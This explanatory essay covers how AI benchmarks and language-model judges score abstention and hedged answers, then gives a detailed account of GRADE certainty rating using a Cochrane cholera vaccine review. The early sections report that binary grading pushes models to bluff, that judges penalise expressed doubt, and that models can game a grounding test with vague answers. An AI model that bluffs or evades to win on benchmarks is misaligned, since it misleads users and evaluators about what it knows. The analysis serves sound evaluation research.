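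Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune models for such tests teach them to bluff. Their proof covers only the scores, and how much training on them changes a given model's behaviour has to be tested. In one suggestive example from the paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

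SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but this removes only part of the incentive to guess. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* not attempted, its F1 score is

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

Wei and colleagues show that a guess raises a model's expected F1 score whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The true threshold is lower, roughly half the model's current F1 score. Suppose a model has answered 40 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, declined 19, and has one left. If it declines the last question, its score is 80/180, or 0.444. If it guesses with probability *q* of being right, its expected score is (80 + 2*q*)/181, which is higher when *q* is above about 0.22.

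Some testers score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". When the research group Epoch AI runs the test that Haas and colleagues built, it tells models that there is no penalty for being wrong and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". It then reports the percentage of correct answers.

One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty, and Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *q* then expects

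*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain.

### Abstaining and hedging

The proof is about abstaining, as in "I don't know." A hedged answer such as "it may increase uptake" still gives an answer and indicates how certain it is, so the proof extends to it only if the grader treats the hedge as an abstention. If the grader ignores the hedge, the hedged and flat answers get the same score.

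Even with penalties for mistakes, the score doesn't depend on whether a model wrote "probably" or "certainly". With a threshold of 0.5, a model that is 60% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and both get 1 point if they are right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and they mention hedging as another way to signal uncertainty. Better treatment of abstentions would not be enough for questions like the cataract one, where "I don't know" is a worse answer than "it may increase uptake" because it leaves out which way the evidence points.

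### Do judge models mark down doubt?

A hedged answer and an unhedged one get the same grade only if the grader ignores the hedge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test whether graders do this. The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing had given to questions from two standard datasets, and that people had already judged correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added to each one either a confident phrase, such as "very confidently", or a doubtful one, such as "I'm not sure". The phrases were among the 20 most common of each type in language model output. People checked that the new versions read naturally and that the added phrases hadn't changed whether the answers were right.

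Five models then judged every version against the reference answer. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | No added phrase | Phrase of confidence | Phrase of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

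GPT-4o rejected about 7% of the correct answers when they were stated plainly and 26% when they expressed doubt. Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the doubtful ones. GPT-4-turbo was the exception and became slightly more lenient. The effect was smaller for New Bing's correct answers, where GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 88.9% to 82.3%. GPT-4o also caught more of GPT-4's wrong answers when they expressed doubt (88.6% instead of 82.1%), which suggests that doubt made it stricter in general. Nine people, three for each version, judged a sample of 100 answers, and their accuracy was almost the same with no added phrase (87.3%) as with a phrase of doubt (87.0%).

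EMBER also has 823 items in which the judge must pick the correct answer from a pair. GPT-4o picked correctly 93.3% of the time when neither answer had an added phrase, and 88.3% when only the correct one expressed doubt. Under the same conditions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly below chance. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added phrases expressing doubt to GPT-4o's answers, that fell to 22.8%, so a leaderboard using such a judge would rank the weaker model first.

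However, the researchers added doubt whether or not it was justified. For example, one answer expresses doubt about whether 53 is the first prime number after 50, which a judge of calibration should mark down. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", also sound close to a refusal. EMBER therefore shows that wording affects judges' verdicts when only correctness should. It doesn't show how judges treat hedges that fit the evidence, though a judge that reacts to the wording itself would probably penalize those too.

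These results are from 2024, and test makers now have much stronger judges. Larger judges were generally more robust in EMBER, but GPT-4o lost 19 points on GPT-4's correct answers, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo lost only about 5. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including one related to assertiveness, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. That paper did not repeat EMBER's test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is itself several generations old. Today's best judges may well have little trouble with hedges. A test maker can easily check by grading the same answers with and without a hedge.

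### When a hedge is evasion

Test makers have good reasons to distrust hedges. A model that adds "may" to every claim is very hard to prove wrong. When Santesso and colleagues surveyed people who write and use systematic reviews, some pointed out that readers could take "may" to mean "may or may not".

A model can also exploit a test by giving vague answers. One part of FACTS checks whether long answers stick to a given document, and a model could do well on it by claiming almost nothing. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy given in a report, and a model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports all of this, yet the reply is nearly useless. Judge models therefore also check whether each answer deals with the request, and any answer that fails this check is counted as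 inaccurate.

But a model that often declines to answer may be avoiding errors rather than being evasive. On the FACTS memory test, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and declined 1.9%, which leaves roughly 41% wrong. GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%, which leaves about 31% wrong. GPT-5's share of correct answers was therefore about one point lower than o3's, but its share of wrong answers was about ten points lower. The difference in errors is even greater between the smaller models. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and about 16% wrong, while o4 mini got 20.4% right and about 69% wrong. These are different models, so the gaps don't come only from their willingness to decline, but it would be odd to call GPT-5 mini less trustworthy than o4 mini.

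Single-source labels are poor tools for identifying evasive answers because they don't record how much doubt the evidence warrants. "Waiving fees may increase uptake" is a fair statement of weak evidence, but "Clot-dissolving drugs may reduce deaths after a heart attack" is evasive, because pooled trials settled that question decades ago. If the labels read only "increases uptake" and "reduces deaths", a grader has to excuse both hedges or penalise both.

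### When a single-source label is right to penalise a hedge

When a fact is settled, any hedge reflects the model's own ignorance. Wout Weghorst did score against Argentina, and an answer that he "may have scored" is less useful than a plain yes. If the model really is unsure, the hedge is honest and better than a confident error, but a test of knowledge can reasonably give it less than full marks. A grader can do this without weighing several sources, and can likewise withhold credit from a list of guesses or an answer too vague to be false.

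A plain answer is also right when the question is about one particular study. If a user asks whether more people had surgery when it was free in the trial that Sightsavers describes, the answer is yes, by 31.1% to 14.4%, and "it may have been more" is a bad answer. If the user asks whether free surgery increases uptake in general, "it may" is the best answer the review supports. A test maker who takes a label from a trial report therefore has to make sure the question is about that trial, not the treatment in general.

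## Rating a body of evidence step by step

Before a reference answer can state how certain the evidence for a treatment is, someone has to rate that evidence. Core GRADE, the 2025 restatement of GRADE by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University and colleagues, explains how in seven *BMJ* articles.

A Cochrane review by Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues (2024), *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*, illustrates the steps well. The reviewers found that two doses of the vaccine Shanchol reduced cholera cases by 37% at one year and by 64% at two years. They rated the certainty of the one-year result as high but the two-year result as only moderate, although both come from the same two trials. They used an older guide, the *GRADE Handbook* by Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), which makes a difference at one step.

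### The question and the target

Raters first divide the question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO), as Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 1*. For Shanchol, the population is children and adults in places where cholera is common. The intervention is two doses of the vaccine, the comparison is a placebo or no vaccine, and the outcome is a laboratory-confirmed case of cholera within one year. Changing "one year" to "two years" creates a different question, which needs its own rating.

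Raters should also write down in advance what might make the effect vary, and in which direction. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) recommends at most three such guesses, because someone who tests many will eventually find a pattern that is due to chance. The cholera reviewers planned to compare age groups, lengths of follow-up and blood groups, but had too little data.

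The reviewers' search returned 1,319 records, and they kept five trials with 462,754 participants. Two of the trials, in Kolkata, India, and Dhaka, Bangladesh, tested two doses of Shanchol. The reviewers pooled the risk ratios from these two trials, giving more weight to the more precise one. The pooled ratio at one year was 0.63, so vaccinated people had a 37% lower risk of cholera than unvaccinated people.

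The rater next decides what the certainty rating is about, which Core GRADE calls the target. If the target is whether the treatment has any effect, the threshold is zero difference. If the target is whether the effect is large enough to matter, the threshold is the minimal important difference (MID), the smallest change in an outcome that patients consider important.

An important effect has to be an absolute one. Halving a risk could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, and patients will care much more about the second. Raters therefore convert the risk ratio into a risk difference:

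Risk difference = baseline risk × (1 − risk ratio)

Suppose 20 in 1,000 unvaccinated people would catch cholera within a year. A risk ratio of 0.63 then means the vaccine prevents 20 × 0.37 = 7.4 cases per 1,000. If only 2 in 1,000 would catch it, the vaccine prevents 0.74 cases per 1,000. With an MID of 5 cases per 1,000, the effect is important at the higher baseline risk and unimportant at the lower one, even though the vaccine reduces risk by 37% in both cases.

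The point estimate, the single best estimate of the effect, then determines the target. If it is larger than the MID, the rater assesses how certain it is that the effect is important, and if it is smaller, how certain it is that the treatment has little or no effect. A rater can therefore be highly certain that a treatment has little or no effect, which is different from not knowing its effect. A rater who chose zero as the threshold normally assesses whether a benefit or a harm exists. But if the estimate is very close to zero, the target becomes little or no effect, so the rater needs an MID after all.

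Guyatt and colleagues accept zero as a threshold partly because reviewers often have little evidence about what patients value. Choosing a minimal important difference (MID) is a value judgement, and two careful raters could choose different ones.

### Starting level and risk of bias

Randomised trials start at high certainty and non-randomised studies start at low certainty. Without randomisation, people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the outcome. For example, people who seek out a cholera vaccine may also be more likely to boil their water. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but some differences usually remain.

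The rater then looks for five kinds of problem, each of which can lower the rating by one level or sometimes two. *Risk of bias* concerns how researchers designed and ran the studies. The rater checks whether treatment assignment was truly random, whether staff could predict the next assignment, whether participants, carers and assessors knew who got what, and how many people dropped out. The risk can differ between outcomes of the same trial. An assessor who knows which patients got the drug may rate their pain too favourably, but is unlikely to be wrong about who died.

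Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, have the rater class each study as having a low or high risk of bias. There is no agreed cut-off. Some review teams class a study as high risk after one serious failing, while others require two or three. The rater then considers how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the pooled estimate:

- If they dominate, the rater pools all the studies and lowers the rating. The suggested cut-off is either more than 65% of the weight or at least 55%.
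- If they don't dominate but give clearly different results, the rater uses only the low-risk studies and doesn't lower the rating.
- If they don't dominate and the results are similar, the rater uses all the studies and doesn't lower the rating, because the failings seem to have done little harm.

In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, for example, trials at high risk of bias suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.41 days, while trials at low risk suggested 1.00 day. The low-risk trials carried 69% of the weight, so the reviewers used their estimate and did not lower the rating of the evidence.

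The direction of a bias also matters. If a flaw would have made the treatment look worse than it is, and the treatment still looks beneficial, the flaw is no reason to doubt the benefit.

The Kolkata trial compared Shanchol with an identical-looking placebo. The Dhaka trial gave its control group nothing, so people knew whether they were in the vaccine group. Some people also moved from vaccinated areas into unvaccinated ones. The Dhaka trial's weight in the one-year result is 61.5%, which lies between the two suggested cut-offs. A rater who classes the trial as having a high risk of bias could therefore decide that it dominates the result and lower the rating. Another could decide that it doesn't, note that the two trials agree fairly well at one year, and keep the rating unchanged. The movement of people probably made the vaccine look less effective than it was, which is a reason not to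 lower the rating. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues did not lower it for risk of bias.

### Inconsistency and the two-year result

*Inconsistency* means unexplained variation between study results. The rater looks at how far apart the point estimates are, how much the confidence intervals overlap, and which side of the threshold each estimate is on. The table gives the risk ratios for two doses of Shanchol, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

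| | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolkata trial | 0.55 (0.34–0.88) | 0.24 (0.19–0.30) | 0.20 (0.15–0.26) |
| Dhaka trial | 0.69 (0.48–1.00) | 0.55 (0.41–0.74) | No data |
| Pooled | 0.63 (0.47–0.85) | 0.36 (0.16–0.81) | 0.20 (0.15–0.26) |
| Certainty | High | Moderate | High |

At one year the two trials broadly agree. At two years the vaccine had reduced cases by 76% in Kolkata but only 45% in Dhaka, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The pooled figure of 64% matches neither result. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues lowered the rating by one level for this unexplained difference, which they note is in the size of the effect.

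Reviewers often summarise such differences with a statistic called I², which estimates how much of the variation between results is more than chance would produce. With two trials, the calculation starts from the logarithms of their risk ratios, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and the standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂:

*Q* = (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

I² = (*Q* − 1) / *Q*, or 0 if this is negative

At one year, the logarithms are −0.60 and −0.37, with standard errors of 0.24 and 0.19. *Q* is 0.56, so I² is 0%. At two years, the logarithms are −1.43 and −0.60, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.15. *Q* rises to 19.9 and I² to 95%.

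Core GRADE warns that I² can mislead, partly because it rises when trials become more precise, even if their results are no further apart. Greater precision explains only a little of the change here. If the standard errors at two years had been as large as those at one year, I² would still have been 86%.

A rater using Core GRADE might well have kept the two-year result at high certainty. Under Guyatt and colleagues' approach, the rater does not lower the rating when estimates differ if most of them are on the same side of the threshold. Both trials found fewer cases among vaccinated people, so their disagreement casts no doubt on the claim that Shanchol prevents some cholera over two years. But Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues used the older definition of certainty, based on closeness to the estimate. By that definition "moderate" makes sense, because the true reduction could easily be nearer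 45% or 76% than 64%. *GRADE guidance 36*, a paper on inconsistency, says that the same evidence can get different ratings for different targets. A test maker who copies "moderate" from the review therefore has to attach it to the 64%, not to the claim that the vaccine prevents some cholera.

The review's rating for another vaccine, Dukoral, is harder to explain. Its two trials in Peru gave risk ratios of 0.14 and 0.39. The intervals again didn't overlap, and I² was 96%, yet the reviewers rated the certainty as high. One trial followed military volunteers for five months, while the other followed a general population for two years and added a booster dose. Those differences might explain the gap, and only unexplained variation counts against a rating, but the reviewers don't give this as their reason. According to the handbook they used, GRADE still requires judgement.

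### Indirectness

*Indirectness*, which also counted against the cataract evidence, is a mismatch between the studies and the question. The participants may be older or sicker than the people the question is about, or the studies may have used a different dose. Researchers may also have measured a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks.

Most such differences don't justify lowering the rating, because relative effects seldom vary much between groups of patients. The rater has to judge whether this one is likely to matter. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody drugs that reduced deaths from covid-19 in trials in 2020 and 2021. The omicron variant then changed the part of the virus that the drugs attach to, and laboratory tests showed that they were much less effective against it. The trials were as good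 as before, but they had become very indirect evidence about current patients. A World Health Organization panel then strongly recommended against the drugs.

Indirect evidence can still be better than direct evidence. One team wanted to know whether mechanical heart valves cause more bleeding than tissue valves in patients on dialysis. The direct studies provided only very low certainty. But people with mechanical valves need long-term blood thinners, so the team pooled five randomised trials of one such drug, warfarin, in other patients. Those on warfarin bled about three times as often. After lowering the rating for indirectness, the team still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves increase bleeding.

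The cholera review includes a similar case. Shanchol's manufacturer had decided to stop making it by the end of 2023, and the reviewers found no trials of its close relative Euvichol that measured cases of cholera. They consider it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results to Euvichol because the two vaccines produce comparable antibody responses. That seems sensible, since the makers use the same strains and procedures. But the high-certainty rating is for Shanchol, so someone writing a reference answer about Euvichol would have to decide whether the difference between the vaccines matters.

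### Imprecision

*Imprecision*, or a wide confidence interval, usually means that the studies included too few people or too few events. The rule has two parts:

1. If the point estimate is beyond the MID, the target is an important effect. The rater lowers the rating if the 95% confidence interval crosses the MID, because the true effect may then be too small to matter.
2. If the point estimate falls short of the MID, the target is little or no effect. The rater lowers the rating if the interval crosses the MID for benefit or the MID for harm, because the true effect may then be important.

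If the threshold is zero and the estimate is clearly different from zero, the rater lowers the rating only when the interval includes zero.

Guyatt and colleagues apply this to deaths among pneumonia patients who took corticosteroids. The pooled trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (interval 6 to 52 fewer). The first three rows of the table follow their discussion. The last row shows how the target can change, using a threshold that few people would choose for deaths.

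| Threshold | Claim the rater assesses | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Lower the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The drugs reduce deaths | No | No |
| MID of 5 per 1,000 | The reduction is important | No | No |
| MID of 10 per 1,000 | The reduction is important | Yes, it includes 6 to 10 | Yes |
| MID of 40 per 1,000 | The effect is unimportant | Yes, it includes 40 to 52 | Yes |

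The rating for the one-year cholera result would also depend on the threshold. The interval of 0.47 to 0.85 excludes a risk ratio of 1, so imprecision would not lower the certainty that the vaccine has an effect. But with the invented baseline of 20 cases per 1,000, the interval runs from 3.0 to 10.6 fewer cases per 1,000. That range crosses an MID of 5, so the certainty that the effect is important would be moderate.

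A very wide interval can lower the certainty by two levels. In a comparison of reduced and standard doses of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the reduced dose led to an estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. If the minimal important difference (MID) is 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so imprecision alone lowers the certainty from high to low. When it is unclear whether to lower the certainty by one level or two, Guyatt and colleagues suggest asking whether "likely" or "may" would describe the result better. This is slightly circular, because the word is supposed to follow from the rating.

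Results that look too good need another check, because large effects are unusual in randomised trials and later trials often fail to confirm them. If the interval stays clear of the threshold but the relative reduction exceeds 40%, or perhaps 30%, the rater compares the total number of participants with the optimal information size. This is the number a single trial would need to detect a modest effect, usually a relative reduction of 20% or 25%, at standard error rates. For a baseline risk of 20% and a reduction to 15%, it is about 900 people per group. If a very large effect came from 150 patients, the sample would fall far short of this size and the rater would lower the rating by one level or more.

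### Publication bias

*Publication bias* arises when researchers, journals or sponsors leave unwelcome results unpublished. One team picked 400 trials at random from a public register and found that 118 had no public results four years after completion. Because raters can't see the missing studies, Guyatt and colleagues allow only two verdicts, "undetected" and "strongly suspected".

A set of small, industry-funded studies is a warning sign of publication bias. For example, a review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids reported large benefits from 11 studies of 40 to 234 participants, all sponsored by industry. Reviewers can also draw a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the pooled estimate. If the small, unfavourable ones are missing, they may not have been published, although small studies can also show larger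 effects for other reasons.

A funnel plot needs at least ten studies to be much use, so it can't help check the two Shanchol trials for publication bias. Both trials were very large and funded by the Gates Foundation, and the governments of South Korea and Sweden also funded the Kolkata trial. The reviewers had searched trial registers as well as journals, and they did not lower the rating.

### Reasons to raise a rating

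Evidence from non-randomised studies can be rated above low certainty if the studies are precise and well conducted. A risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating by one level, and a ratio above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it by two, because hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce such large effects on their own.

The other reason to raise a rating is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. But another factor can produce such a gradient. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The cause was smoking, and people who smoked more also drank more coffee. A rater who suspects a similar confounder shouldn't raise the rating.

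The GRADE Working Group's third reason for raising a rating is that any remaining bias would have worked against the observed effect. Core GRADE uses the direction of bias only when deciding whether to lower a rating.

### One vaccine, several ratings

The reviewers rated the evidence for Shanchol as high certainty at one year, moderate at two, and high again at five. The estimated effect is larger at two years than at one, but less certain. A test maker who labelled every finding about Shanchol "high certainty" would mark a model wrong for expressing some doubt about the two-year estimate of 64%, even though the reviewers had expressed the same doubt.

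The five-year rating also needs some caution. It comes from the Kolkata trial alone, and raters do not lower a rating for inconsistency when there is only one study. Without the Dhaka trial, the two-year risk ratio would have been 0.24, and the reviewers would have had no inconsistency to count against it. The Dhaka trial added to what is known, but the rating fell because the two trials disagreed. A high rating based on one trial is therefore less reassuring than the same rating based on several trials that agree.

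### Why not count the studies?

Because all this takes a lot of work, a test maker may be tempted to count the studies for and against a treatment instead. A study usually counts as favourable if its result is statistically significant, meaning that the 95% confidence interval excludes the value for no effect.

Suppose five trials each give 200 people a drug and 200 a placebo. In each trial, 30 people in the drug group and 40 in the placebo group die. The risk ratio is 0.75, but with so few deaths its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 1.15. None of the results is significant, so if we count trials for and against the drug, the score is 0 to 5 and the drug appears not to work. Pooling the same trials divides the standard error by √5 and narrows the interval to 0.62–0.91, which is fairly clear evidence that the drug prevents deaths.

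A real review of colostrum, the first milk after birth, for preterm babies had a similar result. Four trials with a low risk of bias suggested that babies given colostrum reached full feeds 4.19 days sooner, with an interval from 9.40 days sooner to 1.03 days later. Two trials with a high risk of bias suggested 3.47 days sooner, with an interval that also included no effect. When the reviewers pooled all six trials, the interval ran from 6.77 to 0.33 days sooner.

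Counting can also give the wrong answer when studies are missing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published as positive, and 3 were published as not positive. A reader counting the published trials would therefore find 48 of 51, or 94%, positive, although the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Pooling only the published trials would also have exaggerated the benefit. GRADE requires raters to look for this problem, but a rater without the FDA's records might not have found it.

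For Shanchol, counting significant trial results reverses the reviewers' ratings. At one year the Dhaka result just misses significance, so only one of the two trials counts in the vaccine's favour, whereas both do at two years. The count makes the two-year result look more secure because it ignores how much the size of the effect differs between the trials.

### Why not rank by study type?

Another shortcut is to take the answer from the highest-ranked type of study in an evidence hierarchy. GRADE starts in a similar way, but a rater who stopped there would treat all randomised trials as equally convincing.

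In a review of the antibiotic azithromycin for gum disease, the only trial with a low risk of bias had 28 patients. The percentage of sites that bled was 5.43 points higher with the drug, but the interval ran from 8.96 points lower to 19.82 points higher, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or a large harm. Ranking studies by design would still place this trial above any observational study, however large.

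The opposite mistake is to dismiss good evidence because nobody randomised the patients. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, found that 0.85 in 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Most hierarchies would put the study near the bottom because it had no control group. But people almost never get a perforated bowel in a given month without such a procedure, and Guyatt and colleagues regard a study like this as high-certainty evidence of the harm. If a randomised trial gave 500 people a colonoscopy, the expected number of perforations would be only 0.4. About two thirds of such trials would have none, so someone who trusted only randomised trials could conclude that colonoscopy carries no risk of perforation.

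Babies' sleeping position is a less extreme case. Observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back, with an interval from 2.98 to 6.68. The whole interval is above 2, so the evidence rises from low to moderate certainty. If graders labelled this evidence weak because it includes no randomised trials, they would penalise a model for correctly saying that front sleeping probably increases the risk.

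## How far certainty ratings can be trusted as a standard

Two careful raters could have given the evidence on the cholera vaccine different certainty ratings. If a test maker uses a rating that is one level too high or too low as the reference answer, a model that judged the evidence correctly will lose marks. Ratings therefore have to be more reliable than the answers graded against them.

### Do raters agree?

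Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, had 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. After two training exercises, each rater gave a first impression and then worked through GRADE. The researchers measured agreement with a reliability coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for hardly any. For two raters using first impressions, it was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the members. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 among the students and 0.72 among the members. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same evidence twice, but the students agreed with each other almost as much as the members did, which suggests that the method itself helped.

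These figures seem to describe the average of two people's ratings, which is more reliable than one person's. If *r* is the reliability of a single rater, the standard formula for the average of *k* raters is

Reliability of *k* raters = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reliabilities of 0.66 and 0.72 imply about 0.49 and 0.56 for a single rater. From these, the formula predicts 0.74 to 0.79 for three raters and 0.80 to 0.84 for four, almost exactly what Mustafa and colleagues report. A test maker who uses one rater per label should therefore expect a reliability of about 0.5, even after training.

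Other studies found similar or lower reliability. Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, gave 160 summaries of evidence to 13 professional reviewers, two per summary. Their reliability was 0.56, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.68. Wu, Chung and colleagues, in *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, randomly assigned raters to use GRADE or CHIMERAS on 100 Cochrane reviews. With GRADE, single raters reached only 0.38, and pairs who agreed on a joint rating reached 0.52. CHIMERAS did better, at 0.54 and 0.78, though the researchers had designed it themselves. In *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach*, by Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 22 reviewers used a US government agency's version of the method on ten sets of evidence, and their overall agreement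 was only slight.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, looked at where the disagreements come from. Two experienced reviewers independently rated the evidence in each of three large systematic reviews. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 in a review of bronchiolitis treatments and 0.18 in one on pain after hip fracture. In the third, on shoulder surgery, the raters chose the same level 58% of the time, but kappa couldn't be calculated because one of them gave every outcome the same rating. Agreement on imprecision was poor throughout, with kappas of about 0.2, largely because the raters had no agreed threshold for an important effect. Some raters also thought "very low" should mean no evidence at all.

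Core GRADE asks raters to choose the threshold first, which should remove some of this disagreement. But researchers don't agree on which step is hardest. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* cites a study in which judgements of imprecision were among the most consistent and judgements of indirectness were the least consistent.

Training seems to help raters agree. In *The impact of an online course on agreement rates*, Dorneles, Stein and colleagues (2024) found that 48 Brazilian researchers agreed more with one another, and with a standard answer, after an eight-week course. Harder material doesn't always produce worse agreement. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) had 13 assessors rate network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments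 at once. Agreement on the GRADE ratings, by a different measure, ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 and was highest for the largest and most complex network.

### Do highly rated findings last?

Raters can agree on a certainty rating and still be wrong. Researchers rarely know the true effects, so they usually can't check ratings against them. Gartlehner and colleagues instead checked whether estimates stayed stable as new trials came in.

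The researchers began with 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated as high certainty, each with more than eight randomised trials. They put the trials in order of publication and pooled only the earliest, such as the first four, to recreate what reviewers would have seen at the time. Two raters who did not know the final result then rated each partial collection. An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed. The researchers tried three definitions of "similar".

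In a survey, 208 people who write or use systematic reviews expected at least 86% of high-certainty estimates to remain stable, but 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected no more than 33% of estimates in the lowest certainty category to remain stable, but 54% did even under the strictest definition.

The researchers also calculated a C-index, the chance that an estimate that lasted had a higher rating than one that did not, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings would give 0.50 and perfect ones 1. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58, barely better than chance.

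This result probably understates how far the ratings can be trusted. Every topic in the sample ended with high-certainty evidence, so the trials must have agreed fairly well and early results were more likely than usual to hold up, which would make the low ratings look too strict. Only 17 of the 160 partial collections received a high rating, so the shortfall among high ratings is based on a few cases. Still, hostility to GRADE is an unlikely explanation, since two of the investigators belong to the GRADE Working Group.

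*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) avoids the selection problem by following 150 Cochrane reviews through real updates between 2016 and 2021. The table shows how often the main result kept its direction and its level of statistical significance.

| Rating before the update | Reviews | Result unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
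| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty findings did last longer, though with 29 reviews the true share that lasted could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 98%. Below that level of certainty, the ratings did not clearly separate more durable findings from less durable ones. One reason may be that a very uncertain result often stays uncertain. If a small trial finds no significant effect and an update doesn't either, the result counts as unchanged, even though nobody has learned whether the treatment works.

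This is a problem for a test maker because high ratings are rare. Starck and Boutron (2025), in *Certainty of evidence in Cochrane systematic reviews over 15 years*, used a language model to collect nearly 60,000 ratings from Cochrane reviews. By their preliminary count, 7% were high, 24% moderate, 37% low and 33% very low. In a test with that mix, more than nine in ten labels would depend on distinctions that the 2024 study could not show to matter for stability.

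Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, studied whether the rating itself changed. Their updates came from the same period as the 2024 study's, so the two sets of data are not independent. The odds that a low or very low rating rose to moderate or high were 2.1 times the odds that a moderate or high rating fell to low or very low. Of 39 very low ratings, 9 rose to moderate or high, and no moderate or high rating fell to very low.

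But the change in the average effect did not differ between upgraded and downgraded evidence. Djulbegovic and colleagues take this as a sign that methods for appraising evidence urgently need refinement. The average is a weak test, however, because small trials can err in either direction and the errors may cancel out. The typical size of the change, regardless of direction, is a better test, and it was also similar in the two groups, though only 16 reviews had their evidence downgraded.

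### When well-supported claims turn out to be false

Doctors once advised millions of women to take hormone replacement therapy to prevent heart attacks. As Djulbegovic and colleagues recount, a large body of observational evidence suggested that the therapy cut the risk by 40% to 50%, until a randomised trial found the opposite. Under GRADE, the observational evidence would have started at low certainty, and a reduction of that size (a risk ratio of 0.5 to 0.6) isn't quite large enough to raise the rating. A reference answer from before the trial should therefore have said that the therapy "may" prevent heart attacks. That answer would have described the evidence accurately, even though the therapy did not prevent heart attacks.

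A test has to score certainty and truth separately. At the time, a model's answer deserved full marks for calibration if it used "may prevent" rather than "prevents", and the later trial doesn't make the earlier certainty rating a mistake.

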